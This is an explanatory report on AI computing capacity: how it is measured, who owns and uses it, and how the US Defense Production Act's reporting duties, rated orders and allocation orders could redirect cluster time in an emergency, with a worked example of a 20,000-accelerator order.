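# Emergency powers over computing capacity and researchers' access to shared clusters

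## Computing capacity and how it is rationed

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by passing large amounts of data through it. Running the finished model also takes compute each time someone asks it a question. Start-ups, university groups, government agencies and the largest technology companies need much the same machines, and for most of 2026 they were bidding against each other for them.

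In an emergency, a government may want computing capacity that a company has already promised to other customers, and some governments have legal powers to put their own orders first. In ordinary times, governments also pay for computers that academic researchers share, and somebody has to decide how many hours each researcher gets.

### What compute consists of

The central component of computing capacity for AI is the accelerator, a chip built for AI's parallel arithmetic and usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300, from its Blackwell generation, are newer and faster. An accelerator needs fast memory to hold the model and the data being processed, a network to pass results to other chips, electricity, and a building that can remove the heat. A cluster is many computers joined by a fast network so that they can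 work on one job.

Any of these parts can run short, as memory did in 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year by $20 billion, to about $220 billion, because memory prices had risen.

### How to measure it

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number, so speeds are only comparable at the same precision. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them to "H100-equivalents". Its note on method, *Largest AI Data Center*, divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. On that scale, the largest single site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024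 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months.

Machine time is usually shared out in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour, so a team that holds 1,000 accelerators for 30 days uses 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours. If the chips are H100s, that is at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and real jobs do fewer because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A hundred accelerators running for 300 days also use 720,000 GPU-hours, but for some jobs the two allocations are far from interchangeable.

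Whole sites are usually compared in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, as the biggest site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, Epoch AI estimates, while average consumption is only 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. So a megawatt rating is a poor guide to how many GPU-hours a site delivers.

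### Why scattered chips do not add up to a cluster

A large language model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so developers split it across many. *Agora* (2026) describes the standard training method, in which the chips work in lockstep. Every copy of the model starts each step with identical parameters. The copies exchange their computed corrections and all apply the same update before the next step begins, so one slow link delays every chip. The method therefore depends on a very fast network, chips of the same type, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

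*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts links inside a data centre at over 400 gigabits per second and links between sites at under 10. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured the effect of a similar gap on training a model of 800 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Over internet-grade links of 300 megabits per second, ordinary training ran more than 20 times slower than on a 100-gigabit network. The full run would have taken over 150 days, so the researchers did not try to complete it.

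They did, however, finish a version that compresses what the chips send each other, and over the slow links it matched the quality of the centrally trained model after the same number of steps. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a much larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over connections of only 1 gigabit per second. *SPICE* (2026) reduces traffic by having each machine send a small part of its parameters to more neighbours. Training across sites is therefore possible, but it requires special methods, and a team whose software is built for a fast network cannot move a half-finished run onto scattered chips the week an emergency starts.

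Sellers also treat connected capacity as a separate product. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out large clusters, said on 28 November 2026 that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for tightly connected clusters. Musk has a financial interest in this claim, and the two prices differ less than the trend suggests. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, which it was already charging for large ones.

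A government can use a thousand idle GPUs in twenty places to run many small experiments or finished models. For a large training run, it would probably have to displace whoever holds a connected cluster.

### Why supply cannot grow within weeks

Building a large data centre takes longer than a few weeks. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in "under two years", which Epoch AI presents as extraordinarily fast in *AI data centers*.

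Buying more chips does little to shorten this, because chips now arrive before the electricity to run them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), citing internal emails obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth every month after that. Amazon was storing some of them in warehouses because the intended data centres lacked power, a practice it calls "best business practice." *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都"缺电"，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a fuller account by 龙, adds that plumbers and electricians are so scarce in West Texas that Amazon is paying to house them for the two or three years a project takes. Stored GPUs produce no GPU-hours, and an emergency order for more GPUs would not put them to use.

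Shortages, though, come and go faster than data centres are built. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rental prices by spring 2026 and a rush for the remaining capacity. In mid-October an index of B200 rentals stood at $6.01 per GPU-hour, close to its record. But by the end of November, multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Chinese newswire 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，"大空头"伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The article attributes the drop to a new US export control, which left chips unsold on the American market, and to more expensive financing and delays in building data centres, which reduced demand for chips. Short-term prices fell much less, with the hourly price of a B200 on one platform down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

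This happened because buyers changed their minds or lost permission to buy, not because of a burst of construction. Brokers told The Information, for its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that some developers may have committed to more servers than they could use. Over a few weeks, the total amount of running, connected compute is nearly fixed, so someone who needs a lot more at short notice has to find idle capacity or take over another user's.

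### Five ways of rationing

Computing capacity is rationed mainly by price. Cluster owners rent to whoever pays most or commits for longest, and customers who can do neither lose their place. IT之家, in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是"伪超大规模厂商"* (2026), reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029. Anthropic is to pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in their contract, although the contract allows cancellation on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX has already begun offering other customers a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips that Anthropic may give up, at around $5 per GPU-hour. Renting that whole cluster for 30 days, or 36 million GPU-hours, would cost about $180 million, so university groups cannot compete for it. Long contracts can also make capacity unavailable to others for years, even when it is idle.

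A government can instead use the law to go to the front of the queue. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President steer private industry for national defence. Its main instrument is the rated order, a contract or purchase order that a supplier must fill before its ordinary ones. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines which programmes qualify. The supplier's other customers lose their place in the queue, even if they hold valid contracts, and have no say in the matter.

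An agency needs no special power to rent machine time or buy machines as any customer would, within the budget its legislature has voted. At the October index price, renting 1,000 B200s for 30 days would cost about $4.3 million. The customers who would otherwise have rented them still lose out, but less visibly. The weakness of this method is timing, because an agency that starts shopping after the emergency has begun will find the connected clusters taken. One remedy is a standby agreement, a contract signed in advance that gives the government capacity when it declares an emergency.

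Academic programmes mostly ration computing time by reviewing proposals. A research team writes a proposal saying how much machine time it needs, and reviewers judge the science and the estimate. The programme then decides, in practice on their advice, how many hours to grant on a shared machine. It turns some teams down, and successful teams may get fewer hours than they asked for or have to wait in the machine's queue. Money matters less than in the rental market, but a good proposal takes weeks to write and judge, so ordinary review is slow in a crisis.

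Seizure is the bluntest of the five. The government takes possession of the machines or the building, and the owner and all its customers can lose their places at once. The executive can order a seizure if a law allows it. When President Truman took over American steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so. A cluster is also of little use without the staff who run it, so a government that needs the owner's engineers may get further with an order that leaves the owner in charge.

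### Two meanings of "allocation"

Official texts use "allocation" for two very different acts, so readers can easily mistake a document about one for a document about the other.

In American emergency law, an allocation order is a government order controlling how a supplier's materials, services or facilities are distributed. It goes further than a rated order, which moves a single purchase up the queue. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, set the present standards in its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The current text, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Allocation Actions*, provides for three types:

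- A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive. A cloud company might have to keep part of a cluster free.
- A directive requires it to do something or to stop doing something, which can include diverting a facility from one purpose to another.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use.

Those who receive such an order must comply, and may not charge more for the affected services than they did before. If they cannot comply fully, they must tell the department at once and still do as much as they can. Under the regulation, the government may use allocation orders only where rated orders would not meet the defence need, or would badly disrupt normal economic activity for a long time. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and may not use the orders to ration goods at the retail level. The regulation does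 not mention computers, but "services" and "facilities" are broad terms that could plausibly cover machine time in a data centre.

"Allocation" can also mean a grant of machine time to a research team. In its acknowledgements, *SPICE* thanks IDRIS, a French public computing centre, for access to its machine Jean Zay "under the allocation", followed by five reference numbers. "Award" is a clearer name for such a grant. The team asked for the hours and can leave them unused, and the programme already had the right to share out the machine's time. An allocation order binds a company that did not ask for it, and can take capacity away from customers who are using it.

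Still, the emergency official and the award committee do related jobs. Both give one user machine time that another wanted, and both rely on claims that are hard to verify from outside, such as that a defence programme needs the capacity or that a project needs 720,000 GPU-hours. Both jobs therefore raise the same questions about who may move capacity between users, under what rule, and who checks.

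## Who holds AI compute, and the US order to report it

No government publishes a list of who holds AI compute, so an official who wanted to redirect capacity in an emergency would have to start from estimates. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI and cover the companies that make the chips, own them and use them. These are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, own very little of the hardware they run on.

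From October 2023 to January 2025, a US presidential order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest computing clusters under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

### Makers and owners

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading chips.

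Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

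Location also matters, because a government can most easily give orders about machines on its own territory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else, including Britain and the European Union. China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership. The two estimates use different methods, and the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the gap.

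These numbers go out of date quickly. The ownership estimates run only to the end of 2025, by which time chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's chips by its manufacturing partner Broadcom came to another 2 million.

### How the estimates are made

Companies rarely say how many chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's total chip sales from the company's revenue and average prices, then divides them among customers. Nvidia has said several times that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

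The check led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to about 13% for 2025. Analysts had put the share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there, chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, which is implausible. Epoch AI had less evidence for Amazon and Google, and it assumes that they bought equal amounts from Nvidia in 2025. The total for the five companies is more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total.

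Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median result with a 90% interval. For Google's own chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million. These intervals cover only the uncertainties that the modellers included.

The delay between a chip's sale and its use is probably a bigger problem for emergency planning. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when the vendor books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on. With a three-month delay, about 16 million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would have been in operation by then; with a six-month delay, about 12 million would have been.

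Epoch AI compiles its list of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The list mostly covers sites planned to reach 100 megawatts or more. Epoch AI reports that its estimate of the power available for computing at a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts could easily have 750 or 1,350. The list is accurate enough to show where the big clusters are, but it doesn't show which of them currently have spare capacity.

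### Who uses the machines

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
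| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are much less reliable because their parent companies do not disclose how much of their enormous chip fleets goes to the AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in its models.

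The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working compute if 16 million were in operation, and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see on services such as Instagram.

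An emergency order need not interrupt the training of a leading model. A government could first take capacity that Meta or Google uses to select adverts, if either company could free a connected cluster that way. Even at OpenAI, about half of the compute in 2025 went to research and training, which can usually wait longer than a paying customer's request.

But the leading developers' share is probably growing. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

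### What university groups can use

Most of the evidence on university researchers' compute is out of date. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines, and 41% worked on clusters that could not run one job across several computers. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four consumer graphics cards.

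The survey was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its percentages are rough, but a larger study had similar findings. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, and collected data on thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. The median for accepted papers was four, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Published figures also tend to be too low. Where both numbers were available, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than their paper stated.

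Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey since the 2024 one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it to describe the academic compute gap in November 2026. University groups may have better chips by now, but OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025 alone.

Four GPUs can train a small language model, but not one at the scale of the largest commercial models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from timed runs that four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, could train a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days once the software was tuned. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would have taken 170 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2023 order required developers to report, would take four H100s about 790 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

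Companies also produce most leading AI models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies alone produced 87, universities alone produced one, and five were joint work. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and includes models for being state of the art, historically significant or highly cited, so expensive projects are more likely to appear. Academics still write most of the papers. Of those that Hao and colleagues analysed, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one in industry. Much of the academic work studies or adapts models that companies have already trained.

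Researchers disagree about how much the gap harms science. Hao and colleagues found that papers using more computing power tended to collect more citations, but well-equipped institutions are also well known and well connected, which brings citations too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) uses papers from leading language-processing conferences to argue that extra compute does not guarantee influence. Citation counts also leave out the experiments that researchers could not run for lack of compute.

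The gap between universities is also wide. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023.

### Market power or economies of scale

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman regard this concentration as a problem for government to fix. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) traces it through the layers of the industry, from chips to cloud services to models. Their policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that a few dominant companies can chill investment, harm users and weaken national security. An opinion article, *It's time for the government to regulate AI*, proposes a "public option", a government cloud that competing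 companies and researchers could use.

The counterargument is that concentration lowers costs. A company that buys chips by the hundred thousand can spread the cost of engineers, software and power contracts over all of them. If one big fleet is cheaper to run than ten small ones, an efficient market would produce concentration, and breaking up the owners would make compute more expensive. Narechania accepts part of this argument. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania* describes rising costs as pushing AI towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Narechania sees this as a reason to regulate, as governments do with electricity networks.

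The main question is whether customers get the savings. Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Some of the difference covers electricity, cooling, repairs and a building, which are included in the rental price. The rest may reflect market power, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference each explains.

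The Chinese company DeepSeek complicated the argument in early 2025 by matching American models with what Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* calls "a fraction of the resources". If good models need less compute than people thought, they cost less to build. But ownership of the machines remained concentrated, and the five largest companies held 71% by the end of that year.

Advocates of a public option also worry that outsiders cannot check companies' research, but a public option would help less with this problem. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so a researcher could not reproduce those models even with a million free GPU-hours. Public machines would usefully let more people run their own experiments, but researchers could check a company's experiments only if the company disclosed how it ran them.

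Concentrated ownership makes emergency powers easier for a government to use, because it has few firms to order. Five companies could together free more capacity than thousands of small owners. But an order may harm a company's customers rather than the company itself. If Amazon had to clear a cluster that it rents to Anthropic, Anthropic's work there would stop.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

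President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, and the Federal Register published it on 1 November. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days.

The US order required reports from two groups. Companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models that could threaten national security had to report their training activities, how they protected them, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The order did not require them to report who was using the cluster or how much of it was free, which an official planning an emergency order would also need to know.

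Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order supplied these thresholds:

- A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
- A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

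The order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, since each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would reach the threshold. The order did not specify a precision, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which precision its owner used to count. Google's newer TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so around 22,000 would be enough.

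The first site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s appeared in September 2024. Its computing capacity was almost exactly at the threshold when measured at 16 bits and twice the threshold at 8 bits. By the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or ten times the threshold at 8 bits. A fixed threshold that covered only the very largest clusters in 2024 would have covered many more within two years.

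A cluster just large enough to be reportable, working at full speed, could perform the 10²⁶ operations of a reportable run in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need 29 days. The government would therefore have learned of both the run and the machines capable of it.

### The legal basis and the proposed rule

Both duties relied on the general provisions in Title VII of the DPA. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and study whether American industry can support national defence. It does not let the President reallocate computing capacity or displace customers. Someone who wilfully refuses to comply faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a cluster.

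Section 4.2 also directed cloud companies to report on foreign customers who trained large models on American machines, but this requirement had a different legal basis. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the requirement responded to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

In September 2024, after a trial survey, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the size thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for training runs and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

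### The objection that the order stretched the act

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, argues that Biden had no authority for these requirements. Section 705 lets the President collect information "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the act, which is meant to ensure the supply of goods and services for national defence. Past presidents used the act for goods such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. In Mehra's view, Biden used it to collect abstract knowledge for future regulation, and justified this with worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs that had no clear link to defence. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, and that courts might demand clearer permission from Congress for a step of such economic and political importance.

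The argument is somewhat persuasive against the duty to hand over safety-test results, because knowing that a model gives dangerous answers does not obviously help the government obtain anything. Even for that duty, though, the worries about bias and jobs come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 itself cited national defence and critical infrastructure.

The objection is much weaker against the duty to report clusters. A cluster is a physical productive asset, and counting such assets is close to the ordinary meaning of "industry studies", the term the act uses. The bureau has long used section 705 to survey industries, including semiconductors. A government that may have to put its own orders first also has an obvious reason to know who could fill them. The claim that AI is not in short supply was reasonable in January 2025 but is hard to reconcile with the shortage of compute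 in 2026.

The question became moot before any court ruled on it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule.

### What companies must report now

No federal duty to report large clusters has replaced the one that Trump revoked. Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, deals with the security risks of advanced models. It expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Industry "may" assess its models against these tests, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

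California's SB 53, a binding state law in effect since January 2026, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. It requires the largest developers of those models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require anyone to report a cluster.

Trump's revocation of the order did not change section 705. As long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force, a president can order another survey, and writing to a dozen named companies would be quicker than issuing a general rule. In 2023 and 2024, the Commerce Department took more than ten months after the order to propose a rule. If a government waited for an emergency to ask where the clusters were, it would probably have to place its first orders before it had a full answer.

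## Priority orders under the US Defense Production Act

The government can learn where clusters are through a reporting duty, but to run its own work on them it would need Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the legal basis for rated orders and allocation orders. Title I expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, as it has dozens of times since 1950.

### What Title I allows

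Section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. The President may require companies to perform contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others, and may require any company capable of the work to accept such a contract. The President may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as seems necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to conscript a company's engineers.

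The allocation power covered only materials and facilities until Congress added services in 1991. The change matters for compute because cloud companies sell time on their machines rather than the machines themselves.

In the federal purchasing rules, *Priorities and Allocations* defines national defence to include, beyond the armed forces, energy production, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. An order for computing time to help restore the power grid after a cyberattack could therefore qualify as national defence.

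Under section 101(b), the President may use Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The President must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet the defence need without disrupting the normal market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Section 101(b) requires the findings only for controlling general distribution in the civilian market, which a single contract does not do. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) instead presents them as necessary for any use of Title I. In 1991 Congress wrote a separate condition for energy orders, in section 101(c), that covers priority contracts as well as "materials, services, and facilities", but it left the narrower wording of section 101(b) unchanged. An agency that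 wants 20,000 accelerators from one cloud company therefore does not need to find that compute is scarce.

A national rationing scheme is a harder case, because controlling who could buy accelerators would mean controlling a material, which requires both findings. GPU time looks more like a service, but the act's definition of "materials" includes services ancillary to the use of a product, so a court might require the findings there too. A careful administration would make them anyway. President Trump did so in March 2020 for health and medical resources, and let the health secretary control the distribution of materials "including applicable services".

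### How a rated order works

Presidents have divided the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. Separate departments handle energy, health, food, water and civil transport, while the Commerce Department handles industrial resources. Compute fits best under Commerce, whose regulation has defined "services" and "facilities" since a 2024 revision (Federal Register, *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation*, 2024). The division still changes. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued its own procedures for rated and allocation orders covering energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

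Commerce has authorised other agencies to put ratings on their own orders for approved programmes. The agencies must follow 15 C.F.R. part 700, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in May 2025. There are two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The rating is followed by a programme code, which does not affect priority. A radar contract, for example, might carry DO-A7.

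A rated order must contain:

- the rating and programme code
- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is for national defence and that the supplier must follow the regulation.

The buyer may not ask for more than it needs or for delivery sooner than it needs. The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

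The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness orders, the buyer can shorten these deadlines to as little as 12 hours when a hazard is imminent, or six hours once it has occurred.

If the supplier cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must do the same if a new DO order would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted, but a DX order gives way only to earlier DX orders. The supplier cannot reject a rated order to protect existing unrated orders from ordinary customers, as the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) confirms.

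A supplier may also choose to reject an order if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not supply the item or perform the service
- it has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the US government
- accepting would break another Commerce order under the act or related laws.

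Under the own-use exemption, a company that runs AI accelerators only for its own products, and has rented none out for two years, could reject a rated order for them. If it has rented some out, it must accept rated orders, but only up to the quantity, or the share of its output, that it sold in that time. A rated order may therefore not be enough to clear a cluster that a company uses to select adverts. Under the exemption for regular terms, a company that rents out its largest clusters only by the year might refuse a 90-day order.

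Commerce can override either exemption by directing the supplier to accept the order. It is less clear whether the government can make a company start providing a service it does not already offer. The 2026 order about the Sable pipeline raised this question.

After accepting a priority order, the supplier must postpone unrelated work if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the supplier still cannot resolve the conflict, it should ask the Commerce Department for help.

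The supplier must also pass the rating on. A company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order, for example, must buy its semiconductors with a DO-A3 order, and the chip supplier must do the same with its own suppliers. A cloud company could use its rating to get replacement parts for a cluster, but it would need specific permission to use the rating to expand its data centre. Commerce's system does not cover electricity, so a rated order for machine time would not by itself get the site more power.

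As with the reporting duty in section 705, wilful violation of Title I can bring up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. The fine is small for a large company, so the possibility of prison or a court injunction is a much better reason to comply.

### Does the communications exclusion cover cloud computing?

Commerce cannot apply its priority and allocation powers to communications services covered by Executive Order 13618. President Obama issued that order in 2012 to assign responsibility for keeping government communications working in an emergency.

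The exclusion probably does not cover the rental of accelerators, because a cloud customer sends data to and from the machines but pays mostly for processing. The lines connecting a data centre to the outside world are more likely to be communications services, and telephone and internet carriers have a separate federal priority scheme. An agency might therefore use a rated order to get a cluster but need another procedure to get the bandwidth to load its data. Nobody seems to have tested this boundary in court.

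### How allocation orders work

Commerce must prepare more for an allocation order than for a rated order, because an allocation order can change how a whole industry distributes its output. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* requires a plan that describes the shortage, identifies the suppliers, states how much will go to each purpose and for how long, and assesses the effect on the civilian market. The order must give start and end dates and state how it ranks against DX, DO and unrated orders. Commerce can send it to named companies or publish it for a whole class of companies.

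The three types of allocation order would affect compute in different ways:

- Under a set-aside, every large cloud company might have to keep 5% of its accelerators free for future rated orders.
- Under a directive, a company might have to move a cluster from selecting adverts to modelling an epidemic. The rules on allocation orders contain no exemption for machines that a company keeps for its own use.
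- Under an allotment, the government might cap the number of accelerators that companies may use to train commercial models.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has pointed out that the allocation power long went unused, but the government has since resumed using it. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country, and in August 2026 the Commerce Department used it for scrap.

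The 2026 directive applies to tungsten scrap and "black mass", shredded material from lithium-ion batteries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap* (2026) explains that sellers must reserve all their monthly sales for US buyers from 27 August 2026 to 27 August 2027. Sellers can ask for an exception, for instance because of exceptional hardship, and Commerce intends to answer within 14 days. They must comply while they wait, unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing.

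The order controlled the general distribution of a material, so it needed the findings in section 101(b). Trump made them on 30 July in the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026). Commerce published the order a week later, without the usual public consultation, and it took effect three weeks after that. Even without consultation, control began four weeks after the findings, whereas a supplier may have only six hours to answer an emergency rated order. Enforcement would also be harder for compute, because customs officers can detain a shipment of scrap but cannot inspect how a cloud company divides up its GPU-hours.

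### A worked example: 20,000 accelerators for 90 days

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators, of which 95,000 are under unrated customer contracts and 5,000 are free. The Defense Department places a DO order for 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 43.2 million GPU-hours (20,000 × 24 × 90).

The company cannot reject the order just because most of its capacity is in use. It can use its 5,000 free accelerators but must take the other 15,000 from customers, who lose 32.4 million GPU-hours. If the chips are B200s at October's index price of $6.01 per GPU-hour, the department pays about $260 million for all 20,000.

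The regulation does not specify which unrated customers should lose capacity. The company could cut every contract by about 16%, or take all 15,000 accelerators from one customer. It has a commercial reason to protect the customers who spend most, so start-ups and university groups could easily lose capacity first.

The company has less choice if the department needs a connected cluster. If the 5,000 free accelerators are scattered, the company may have to clear 20,000 connected ones, which one or two AI developers are probably using. It could offer those developers the scattered accelerators in return, but these would be poorly suited to a large training run.

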